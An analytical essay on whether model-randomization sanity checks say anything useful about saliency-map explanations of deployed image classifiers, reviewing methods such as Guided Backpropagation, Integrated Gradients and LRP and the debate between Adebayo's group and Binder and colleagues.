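# Do model-randomization checks tell us anything about explanations of a deployed model?

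## How the model-randomization check works

A model-randomization check tests methods that explain the predictions of neural networks. A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are mostly right. To run the check, a researcher computes an explanation of one prediction, replaces some or all of the trained weights with random values, computes the explanation again and compares the two. A network whose weights are all random predicts nothing useful, so an explanation that hardly changes cannot have depended much on what the network had learned. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper, first reported such comparisons. Within months the group published a longer conference paper that presented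 the check as a minimum requirement for any explanation.

However, nobody deploys the randomized network. A doctor looking at a heatmap over an X-ray, or an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction, uses only the trained one, and it is not obvious what a comparison with a randomized copy tells them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects that partly randomized networks become increasingly implausible. Knowing exactly what the check compares helps in weighing that objection, because some of the check's results depend on choices that a short description leaves out.

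### Saliency maps and how to compute them

The explanations at issue are saliency maps, which give each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, a score to express how much that part mattered to the output. Most software shows the map as a heatmap over the image. Saliency maps are hard to judge because there is no known correct map to compare them with. A classifier returns a single score for a class, and as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, there are infinitely many ways to divide that score among the image's thousands of pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) add in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when a map looks wrong, either the attribution method or the network itself may be at fault, and they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish the two cases.

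The simplest attribution method is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as one pixel changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used its absolute value, reasoning that a large derivative of either sign marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. This comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient multiplied by its value is exactly what that feature adds to the output. The result is negative when a feature lowers the score.

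The gradient is zero wherever the network's output has levelled off, even if the input did a great deal to bring it there. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, usually a black picture for images, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the change in that pixel between the baseline and the image. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline. Because of the multiplication, a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always scores zero, whatever the network.

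Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient stops at any unit whose input was negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also discarded every negative value in the backward signal. This gave much sharper pictures, but the signal that reaches the pixels is no longer a true gradient.

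Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that each show where some learned pattern occurs in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) averaged the gradient of the class score over each grid, used the averages as weights in a sum of the grids, and set negative totals to zero. In one common network, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells. For finer detail, they enlarged this map and multiplied it pixel by pixel by the Guided Backpropagation map, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

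*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, by fixed rules. Wang and colleagues note that one of LRP's many variants, ε-LRP, is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks, apart from a scaling factor and some numerical detail.

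### The procedure

The researcher computes a trained network's saliency map for one image and class, then randomizes the network's weights. Adebayo's group used three randomization schemes. Full randomization gives every weight in the network a new random value. Top-down, or cascading, randomization starts at the output layer and moves towards the input one layer at a time, and layers already randomized stay random. After each step, the researcher computes a new map for the same image and class. Single-layer randomization randomizes one layer and leaves all the others at their trained values. The cascade shows how far down from the output the randomization must go before the map changes, while the single-layer runs show whether the map depends on a particular layer at all.

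The group randomized their main network, Inception v3, in whole blocks of layers over 17 stages, replacing the biases and normalization variables along with the filter weights. They drew the new values from a bell curve with the tails cut off, and draws from a uniform distribution gave the same findings. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the longer paper, had asked how much the results depended on the kind of random values, and what would happen if the cascade started at the input. The appendix of the published paper includes a run in that order.

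Next, the researcher needs a number for how similar the two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues began with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, not their sizes. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels identically, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. They chose it because they thought the ranking of an input's parts is what makes an explanation useful. In the longer paper, they compute it twice, once with the signs left in and once on absolute values, where strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it.

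For photographs the group added SSIM, a score that compares small patches of two pictures at the same position. In the form that Binder and colleagues give, the score for a patch is

(2ab + C₁) / (a² + b² + C₁) × (2c + C₂) / (s² + t² + C₂),

where a and b are the mean values of the patch in the two maps, s² and t² the variances, c the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants that depend on the range of the values. The left-hand fraction is near 1 when the patches are equally bright on average, and the right-hand one when they rise and fall together. A fourth score compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

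To find out what a low score looks like, the group compared real gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. All four scores were within about 0.002 of zero. A score well above zero therefore reflects something the two maps share, but it cannot be used to distinguish a shared dependence on the network from a shared dependence on the photograph.

### What the group found

The main experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional network for classifying photographs, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures in a thousand classes. The group also tested a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Before randomization, the small convolutional network reached 99.2 percent accuracy on the digits and the fully connected one reached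 98.7 percent.

The gradient and Grad-CAM changed markedly once randomization began at the output layer. Grad-CAM changed because it weights its feature maps using a gradient that passes through the top of the network. Random values there scramble the weights immediately, even while the feature maps are still intact.

Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed as the researchers randomized one block of the network after another, and they kept showing the same crisp outline of the object. The researchers also tried the method on a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a completely random copy. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

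They reported the same insensitivity for Guided Grad-CAM, but that result deserves more caution. A NIPS reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted paper looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation pictures beside them. They should have differed, because Guided Grad-CAM is a product with Grad-CAM as one factor, so it has to be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In at least one picture it was not. If Grad-CAM changes under randomization, one would expect the product to change too.

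Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. Their maps still looked much the same after many blocks were randomized, and the map for a photograph of a bird still visibly showed the bird. SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed fairly high, but the rank correlation with signs dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on which similarity score is used.

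The longer paper also contains a data-randomization test, which is easy to confuse with the check on weights. In this test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe may be labeled "shirt", and trains a new network on them. The group trained the network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the false labels; on new images it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Both networks are fully trained, so neither has random weights. In the slides for their NIPS talk, the group said that explanations from the two kinds of network do not convey different messages. A reviewer was not wholly convinced that this counts against the maps, because the features that help a network memorize an image may also help it classify the image. That doubt does not apply to random weights, because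 they store nothing memorized from training.

### A worked example

A linear model with three inputs shows why gradient times input can either pass or fail the check. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The input is (4, 1, 0), the trained weights are (2, −1, 3) and the random weights are (−1, 3, 2). The trained model's output is 8 − 1 + 0 = 7, and the randomized model's is −4 + 3 + 0 = −1.

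In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same numbers as gradient times input. The lower half of the table therefore covers both methods. The last column gives the average correlation if we keep the trained weights fixed and repeatedly draw the random ones, independently, from a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Map | Trained | Randomized | Spearman correlation | Average over many draws |
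|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 3, 2) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient, signed | (2, −1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | (8, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | 1 | about 0.92 |
| Gradient times input, signed | (8, −1, 0) | (−4, 3, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The −0.5 comes from ranking each model's absolute gradients from smallest to largest. The ranks are (2, 1, 3) for the trained model and (1, 3, 2) for the randomized model. The differences are 1, −2 and 1, and their squares sum to 6. Spearman's formula for three items then gives 1 − (6 × 6)/24 = −0.5. The method passes, and the sign makes no difference here.

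Multiplying by the input changes the correlation to 1, because the input values nearly fix the ranking whatever the weights are. The third feature has the largest trained weight, but its value is 0, so its product is always 0 and it ranks last in absolute terms. The first feature has the value 4 and the second has the value 1, so the first ranks ahead of the second unless the second's random weight is more than four times the size of the first's, which happens in roughly 16 percent of draws. Taken alone, a correlation of 1 would suggest that the method doesn't depend on the model.

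With the signs restored, the same two maps have a correlation of −1, because the first feature raises the output and the second lowers it in the trained model, and the random weights happen to reverse both effects. The last two rows of the table differ only in how they treat the minus signs. The −1 depends on this particular draw of random weights. Flipping their signs would make it +1, so the average over draws is 0, which is roughly what the group measured for signed maps in real networks.

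The failure on absolute values thus occurs because the product contains the input, which randomization does not change, and taking the absolute value removes the part of the product that only the weights can determine.

### The dispute over signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this case for Integrated Gradients, which they had helped invent, in *A Note about*, a reply to the workshop paper. The workshop paper had claimed broadly that random and trained networks give visually and numerically similar explanations, and it had taken absolute values before comparing them. On MNIST, it found rank correlations near 1 for Integrated Gradients as the network was randomized. Sundararajan and Taly traced these high correlations to the loss of signs and to the black pixels.

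The black pixels matter because they make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image and, since the baseline is also black, score exactly zero under any network. When two lists share a large block of zeros, their rank correlation is high whatever the rest contains. With two lists of random positive numbers, setting the same half of the positions to zero raised the correlation above 0.8. So the authors dropped the black pixels and recomputed the correlation over 50 images, still on absolute values. It fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off around 0.4.

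That remaining correlation could have reflected a real insensitivity to the weights. To find out, they multiplied an image's pixel values by two independent sets of random numbers and compared the products. The average correlation was 0.424, close to the level at which the curve had flattened. The comparison involved no network, so the 0.4 measures how much of the ranking the input alone determines, as the value 4 does in the worked example. When they put the black pixels back and kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

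This seems right about the numbers. Integrated Gradients divides a difference in output into shares, which can only add up to that difference if some of them can be negative. In the worked example, the signed scores sum to the output of 7, while the absolute scores sum to 9, which is not a quantity the model computed. A single rule for all methods would not make sense, because the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues uses absolute values by definition and Grad-CAM already sets its negative totals to zero. Adebayo and colleagues later marked the workshop paper as subsumed by the longer one, where they said they had addressed the reply. The longer paper reports the correlation with and without absolute values. Binder and colleagues also count Integrated Gradients as passing when the comparison uses signed maps.

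The reply tested one method on one set of digits, and it explicitly claims only that the workshop paper failed to show that saliency maps are untrustworthy. Its argument does not defend Guided Backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input. Even for gradient times input, one of the NIPS reviewers thought the real problem was the input factor, because it treats black as the absence of anything. That is reasonable for a pen stroke on an empty page but arbitrary for a photograph, where a black object may determine the class.

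Someone using the trained network will usually look at a heatmap and seldom compute a rank correlation. If the heatmap shows absolute values, the outline of the object will appear for any set of weights. Sundararajan and Taly proposed showing positive and negative scores in separate channels. In their pictures of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit then flipped from positive to negative as the network was randomized, and whole strokes broke into disjointed pieces. But they had scaled each picture to the full range of brightness, so a viewer could not see that the sum of the scores was shrinking toward zero.

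## The argument that an explanation must depend on the model

The dispute over signs is about how to measure the difference between two maps, but the reason to expect a difference is simpler and does not depend on any score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the longer of the group's two papers, explains it in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same. Every explanation method has some, and many are harmless. If someone swaps two hidden units along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the network computes the same thing, so a good map should not change. An invariance becomes a fault when the task requires telling apart two cases for which the method gives the same output.

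Suppose an engineer uses a saliency map to look for a fault in a network's weights. If the method would draw the same map whatever the weights were, it would also draw that map for a network without the fault, so the map cannot help her find it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that we can safely reject a method for a task if its output stays the same when the task requires it to change. Their examples of such tasks include debugging a model and explaining the relationship it learned between inputs and outputs. They modelled the check on randomization tests in statistics, which compare a natural experiment with an artificially randomized one.

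The weak point in this argument is the phrase "whatever the weights were". The check compares the trained network with a few random copies, but the engineer needs to know whether the map would differ between two networks that somebody might train. Binder and colleagues raise this objection. One way to answer it is to find out why a method ignores the weights. If the reason applies to any weights, or to trained weights in particular, the argument doesn't need the random copies as evidence.

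### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps from Inception v3, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. The closest matches by SSIM came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had barely reacted to randomization. The group warns of confirmation bias, in which someone who knows that the network answered "bird" sees the outline of a bird and takes it for the network's reason.

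A map that resembles an edge detector's output may still be correct. If a network recognized birds by their outlines, an accurate map of what it used would be full of outlines. But an edge detector can produce a similar map without any model, so the plausibility of such a map is no evidence that it describes the model.

The group also used a toy network to work out where the edges might come from. The network slides a single three-by-three filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. The pattern of active units is constant across an evenly shaded region and changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. Even the true gradient therefore shows edges in this network. They suggest only tentatively that something similar holds for deeper networks.

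### What failing and passing mean

A method that fails a model-randomization check is unsuitable for tasks that depend on what the network learned, but passing rules out only one way a method can be wrong. For example, a procedure that printed the weights as a grey pattern would pass, because its output would change completely under randomization, yet it would explain nothing. The paper's conclusion describes the work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

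Adebayo and colleagues also concede that a map can be informative without depending on the weights. A network's architecture favours some patterns over others even before training. Earlier work had found that random networks provide usable features for classification, and that a randomly initialized network fitted to a single image can remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. A map that depends only on the architecture might therefore reveal something about this preference. They would allow such maps only for tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough, which excludes nearly everything a doctor or an engineer would want from them.

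### How Guided Backpropagation redraws its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found a mechanism for the method that did worst on the check. They started with a small convolutional network with random weights. Take one patch y of the image, a filter wᵢ, and the weight vᵢ that connects the filter's output at that position to the class score. The patch's part of the map is then proportional to

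Σ h(vᵢ) wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0.

For the ordinary gradient, h(v) is just v. For Guided Backpropagation, h(v) is v when v is positive and zero otherwise.

The filters are like arrows pointing in random directions. The ReLU units keep only the arrows on the same side as the patch, so the average of the remaining arrows points along the patch. The ordinary gradient multiplies each remaining arrow by a vᵢ that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the arrows largely cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative vᵢ and adds up only positive multiples of the remaining arrows, so the sum again points along the patch. Together, the patches reproduce the input image. The class affects the calculation only through the vᵢ, so another class would select a different random half of the remaining arrows, with the same average.

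The approximation needs many filters relative to the size of a patch. For filters with 27 weights each, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Fully connected networks, where each unit takes the whole image as input, do much worse. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken image, the reconstruction was poorer than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

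Trained weights are not random, so trained networks need a different argument. The first layer of a trained network contains many edge-detecting filters, and patches without edges tend not to activate them. Later layers discard more, leaving a partial copy of the input, mostly the outlines of the main object. The paper then argues that this copy hardly depends on the class. Its reason is that different units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a widely used image network with 16 layers of weights, have very similar distributions of incoming weights and should therefore send back nearly the same picture. This step is weaker than the theorem, because the paper shows the distributions for only two units, and two units can have identical distributions while giving their large weights to quite different features.

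The experiments on the trained VGG-16 are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, the authors picked two classes at random and measured the distance between their maps. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered the pixels of a panda photograph very slightly, but enough for the network to call it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

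Another experiment used trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights in the later ones. When the convolutional layers were trained, Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same map whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. The convolutional weights did affect the map. With a fully random VGG-16, the map reproduced every detail of the photograph, while with the trained network it left out the background. Randomizing only the first layer of the trained network blurred the map.

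So calling Guided Backpropagation independent of the model, as the original experiments suggested, is too strong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report confirming a bug in the original code that had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers were randomized. The insensitivity to later layers remains after the bug is fixed, and it is more serious because the last layer decides between the classes.

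### How repeated sharing erases the class

Sixt and colleagues tested other methods that alter the backward pass and found the same problem in most of them, including common forms of LRP. They also proved why it occurs in one group of these methods.

That group uses the z⁺ rule, which passes a relevance score back from each unit to the units that feed it. Each feeding unit's contribution is its activation times the connecting weight. The rule ignores negative contributions and divides the score among the positive ones in proportion to their size. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 all use this rule. Passing scores back through one layer is the same as multiplying them by a matrix with no negative entries, so passing them back through the network multiplies them by a series of such matrices.

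As an example, we use a network with two units in every layer and two classes, cat and dog. For simplicity, we assume that every layer has the same sharing matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The first column means that the first unit in a layer passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 percent to the second. We explain "cat" by starting with all the relevance on the first output, and "dog" by starting with all of it on the second. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles.

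| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.999 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 |

The gap between the two explanations shrinks to 30 percent of its previous size at each layer, and both approach (0.571, 0.429). Each step replaces the two lists with weighted averages of the same two columns, and because no weight is negative, averaging can only bring the lists closer together. Sixt and colleagues describe this geometrically. The columns of the product span a cone, and multiplying by another matrix gives columns inside that cone, so the cone narrows towards a single line.

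A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column c has rank one. Multiplying it by any list of scores v gives a multiple of c, so v can affect only the size of the result. Software removes this effect too when it rescales a saliency map for display. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

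Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) rotates every list by the same angle, so the cat and dog scores would stay at right angles after any number of such layers.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of roughly VGG-16's dimensions, the columns became indistinguishable to the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each unit receives input from only a small neighbourhood. If the filters cover a single pixel, convergence happens separately at each position, and relevance from the layers above can still make one region brighter than another.

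### What happens in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on small colour pictures, using 200 validation images. In one example, they used LRP with the z⁺ rule to explain VGG-16's output for the same image twice, once for "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371.

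They then compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class across the images. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Top-down randomization on the same network split the methods into the same two groups, and the converging ones kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole map, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score, which made this test stricter on the methods. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, because the last layer could still contribute only a flipped sign, but someone who cares about signs would count such a map as changed.

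Their own measure, cosine similarity convergence, keeps the trained weights unchanged. It replaces the relevance scores at a late layer with random numbers, sends them back through the network by the method's usual rule, and repeats this with a second set of random numbers. If the two results point in the same direction at the input, the lower layers have erased the difference between the starting scores. They traced 1,000 paths, using five random vectors per image. All methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT, the basic LRP rule and, on VGG-16, one LRP variant that gives negative contributions a heavy weight. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺ rule was within one millionth of 1.

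It matters little for the z⁺ rule that the random scores resemble no real class, although one could object to them much as Binder and colleagues object to random weights. The rule's backward pass is a matrix multiplication, and if the matrix has rank one, it sends every input in the same direction, whether or not the input is realistic. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero during its backward pass, so that pass is not a matrix multiplication and the theorem does not apply. Comparing real classes is the better test for that method.

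The exceptions fit the explanation. The basic LRP rule, which is in effect gradient times input, keeps negative contributions. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations on the image with those on a reference image, tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too. They argue that Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and methods that only alter the input and observe the output do not have this particular problem, because none of them modifies the backward pass in this way.

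Attempts to repair LRP show that a method can do better on the randomization check and still keep part of the defect. One popular recipe uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers and a converging rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights mostly changes how bright each region of the resulting map is, while the fine detail inside each region stays the same. On ResNet-50, the recipe did not remove the convergence across the whole image. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the result depend more on the class, but the two original maps still converge.

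### What the mechanisms leave open

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, object that the rank-one result covers LRP but not Guided Backpropagation, while the reconstruction result of Nie and colleagues covers Guided Backpropagation but not LRP, even though the two methods produce similar pictures. They propose that both methods work by discarding negative terms in the backward pass. This brings the backward signal at each layer closer to that layer's activations, and a signal that matches the activations at one layer matches them better at the layer below, down to the input, where the activations are the image. The process still works with random weights, because randomly directed filters are particularly good at reproducing their input.

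If that is right, other changes to the top layers should alter the maps. Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by deleting weights rather than randomizing them. In the linear layer, they kept the connections from only 0.25 percent of the input units, and in convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps lost much of their content. This result counts against the simple claim that these methods ignore the top of the network. It may be weaker evidence against the rank-one theorem, because the theorem excludes matrices with all-zero columns or columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights tends to produce both.

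They also suggest that users have misread the maps. They think a map shows the part of the input that gets through the network's filters, not how important each pixel is for a class. To test whether that part is enough for the decision, they fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's original prediction was more often right when its decision from the map was nearly the same as its decision from the photograph. So a map that fails the randomization check may still carry information about how a trained network behaves. It is less clear how much of that information comes from the method, and it would help to know how well a plain edge drawing does in the same test.

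This reading does not help someone who wants to know why the network predicted "cat". The comparisons between classes involve no random weights, so a user who gets the same map for "cat" and "dog" is seeing the defect in the trained network, on an ordinary image. For methods that ignore the later layers, it is therefore hard to maintain that failing the check has no bearing on real use. Networks that differ mainly near the output can also arise in practice. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) adapted pretrained networks to medical and animal images by first training only the classification head, with the feature extractor frozen, and then training all the layers together. Two networks whose training stopped after the first stage could classify an image differently and still receive the same map from a method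 that ignores the head.

However, a user can find this defect without the check by explaining two classes on one image and comparing the maps. This takes two backward passes and no randomized network, and the result bears directly on the user's question. A poor result on the check also does not always indicate this defect. Gradient times input does poorly when one compares absolute values, yet its maps did change with the class. A known mechanism links failing the check to ignoring the class in particular methods, but one cannot assume that the same link holds for a new method that fails.

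Whether the defect matters also depends on the task, as we would expect from the invariance argument. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the disease affects the whole brain and can be predicted from local, low-level features. The explanation doesn't have to distinguish one object from another, so a map that ignores the later layers may do little harm. They think the usual test sets hid the problem for a similar reason, since most images in those sets contain objects of only one class.

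### Use of the check in 2026

Recent papers differ in how much weight they give the check. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list sanity-check failures as one of five common ways attributions go wrong, along with problems such as sensitivity to the chosen baseline and manipulation by an adversary. They trace each failure to the mathematical assumptions behind the method, and hold that an attribution has meaning only relative to those assumptions. This is close to the original proposal, in which failing the check counts against a method for particular purposes.

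Cedro and Chlebus judged explanations of 11 vision models mainly by whether the highlighted pixels fell inside regions that people had marked. As a secondary finding, they report that pretraining made the explanations depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently improve the localization scores. A map can therefore depend more on what a network has learned without more closely matching the region a clinician would mark, and we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the map or the network is responsible for a poor match.

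*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) cites the original paper as work on validating explanations, but its main comparison of new and old saliency methods measures faithfulness, localization and robustness to small changes in the input, with no randomization score. Guided Backpropagation is among the strongest older methods in that comparison. On VGG-16, its most highlighted pixel lay inside the object in up to 88.7 percent of images, compared with 45.8 percent for random maps.

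A test of sensitivity to the class or the weights would have been especially useful for one of their new methods, SplitLRP, which rewrites the network as the difference of two networks with only non-negative weights and passes relevance back through them. Sixt and colleagues proved that the class fades from the map in this setting when the activations are also non-negative. SplitLRP's corrections to the activations, or its subtraction of one relevance map from the other, might prevent this. We cannot tell from high localization scores whether they do, because a map that ignores the class can still highlight the right place in an image with one object.

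## The argument that a randomized network resembles no deployed model

The z⁺ rule removes information about the class from its explanations even in trained networks, so we can show that it is flawed without using a randomized network. For most attribution methods, nobody has found a mechanism that does this. If one of those methods fails the check, the only evidence against it is the comparison with a randomized network, and Binder and colleagues doubt that this comparison is relevant in practice.

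In a few sentences, they object that randomization turns a trained network into a "predominantly implausible model given the training data", meaning that training on those data would not produce those weights. They therefore find it unclear which practical aspect of the trained network the check measures. The check seems to them unrelated to any use of a well-trained model in deployment.

After full randomization, Inception v3 would pick the right one of a thousand classes for about one photograph in a thousand. Halfway through a top-down cascade, the lower layers still respond to learned patterns such as fur or feathers, but the upper layers combine these responses at random. An engineer would notice the damage from the error rate long before looking at a saliency map.

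The objection to randomized networks cannot just be that they are unusual, though, because the occlusion tests that Binder and colleagues use for comparison also produce unusual cases. Hiding part of a photograph creates a picture unlike any in the training set, and Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a network's score may fall only because it never saw such a picture in training. Binder and colleagues accept this, and add that different ways of hiding a region give different measurements. They argue that occlusion differs from randomization because it changes the input and leaves the trained network alone, so the result still concerns the deployed network.

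Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, is more critical of occlusion, arguing that neither it nor model randomization can settle whether the explanation or the network is to blame for a poor result. In one example, an evaluator hides the parts of a bird photograph that an explanation had correctly ranked as important. The network still classifies the photograph as a bird, so the explanation is blamed for what may be the network's mistake. Keeping the trained network fixed is therefore only a partial remedy, since the test still depends on how that network handles pictures it was never trained for.

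### Two versions of the objection

The paper by Binder and colleagues has two versions, a 2022 preprint and one published in 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Both contain the implausibility claim, but the text around it is milder in the conference version. In the preprint's abstract, Binder and colleagues describe the check as "often overestimated" and treated as a sole criterion for choosing methods. In the conference version, they write that people can overinterpret it if they treat it as a primary criterion. In the preprint's conclusion, they argue against using top-down randomization to rank methods, while in the later conclusion they caution against relying on any single test and recommend a combination. Both abstracts still end by calling the check inadequate for ranking.

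Two smaller changes directly affect the objection. The preprint concludes that the missing link to practice makes it "challenging" to suggest an improvement to the check. The conference version drops that sentence and adds to its conclusion that randomizing from the bottom up might partly solve one of the problems.

The other change, a single word, narrows the claim from the deployment of a well-trained model in the preprint to a "fixed" well-trained model in the conference version. Developers often compare networks, for example when they retrain one or choose between two candidates, and they need an explanation that changes when the network does. The doctor with one approved network never swaps it for another, but she still needs a method that responds to the weights, because she looks at the map to find out what the network relies on. As far as she knows, her network could be any of several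 quite different ones.

### What the objection leaves standing

Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good attribution method should respond to a model's parameters. They say that their results are compatible with the overall claim of Adebayo's group, and that a method can fail the check for reasons other than ignoring the weights. They reject ranking methods by their similarity scores, but would keep the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect on the explanation.

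The wording changed here too. According to the preprint, the score should not be used "to discriminate between two methods that pass the randomization test". The conference version omits the condition that both methods pass. The preprint's wording is more coherent, because the later wording, taken literally, would forbid us to prefer a method that passes to one that fails, which would leave the yes-or-no test without a purpose.

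The concession also fits poorly with the implausibility objection. If a comparison with a random network has no bearing on practice, neither does a yes-or-no answer from that comparison. The paper's theorems and occlusion experiment support the separate complaint about ranking, which concerns what the size of the score means, but they do not show that the comparison is irrelevant.

A yes-or-no test also needs a rule for what counts as a yes. Guided Backpropagation's maps change somewhat when the convolutional layers become random, so even this method passes if any change counts as a yes. Anyone who wants it to fail must choose a cut-off on the similarity score, and Binder and colleagues propose none. Any cut-off would share some of the problems of ranking, since noise in a map can also lower its score below the cut-off.

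Researchers often treat the check as more than a yes-or-no test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity because an explanation that stays unchanged after randomization is probably generic. That reason supports only a yes-or-no test, but the usual procedure the review describes produces a similarity score. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which introduces a method for explaining distances between a network's internal representations of two inputs, describes a complete change in the maps as the desirable result. In its top-down test, the rank correlations with the original map lay between −0.24 and 0.28. On the reading that Binder and colleagues allow, all these correlations count equally as a change, so 0.02 is no better than 0.28.

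### The argument in steps

The objection is short enough that we have to supply part of it. One reconstruction is:

1. In deployment, people use explanations to learn about one fixed, well-trained network.
2. The check compares that network's explanation with the explanation of a network that no training on the data would produce.
3. A test is informative about a use only if the thing it varies also varies in that use.
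4. Therefore, the check is not informative about explanations of a deployed network.

Binder and colleagues never state the third premise, and their conclusion is more cautious than the fourth line. But they need something like that premise, because without it nothing follows from the random network being odd. The first two premises are roughly true, so whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on the third.

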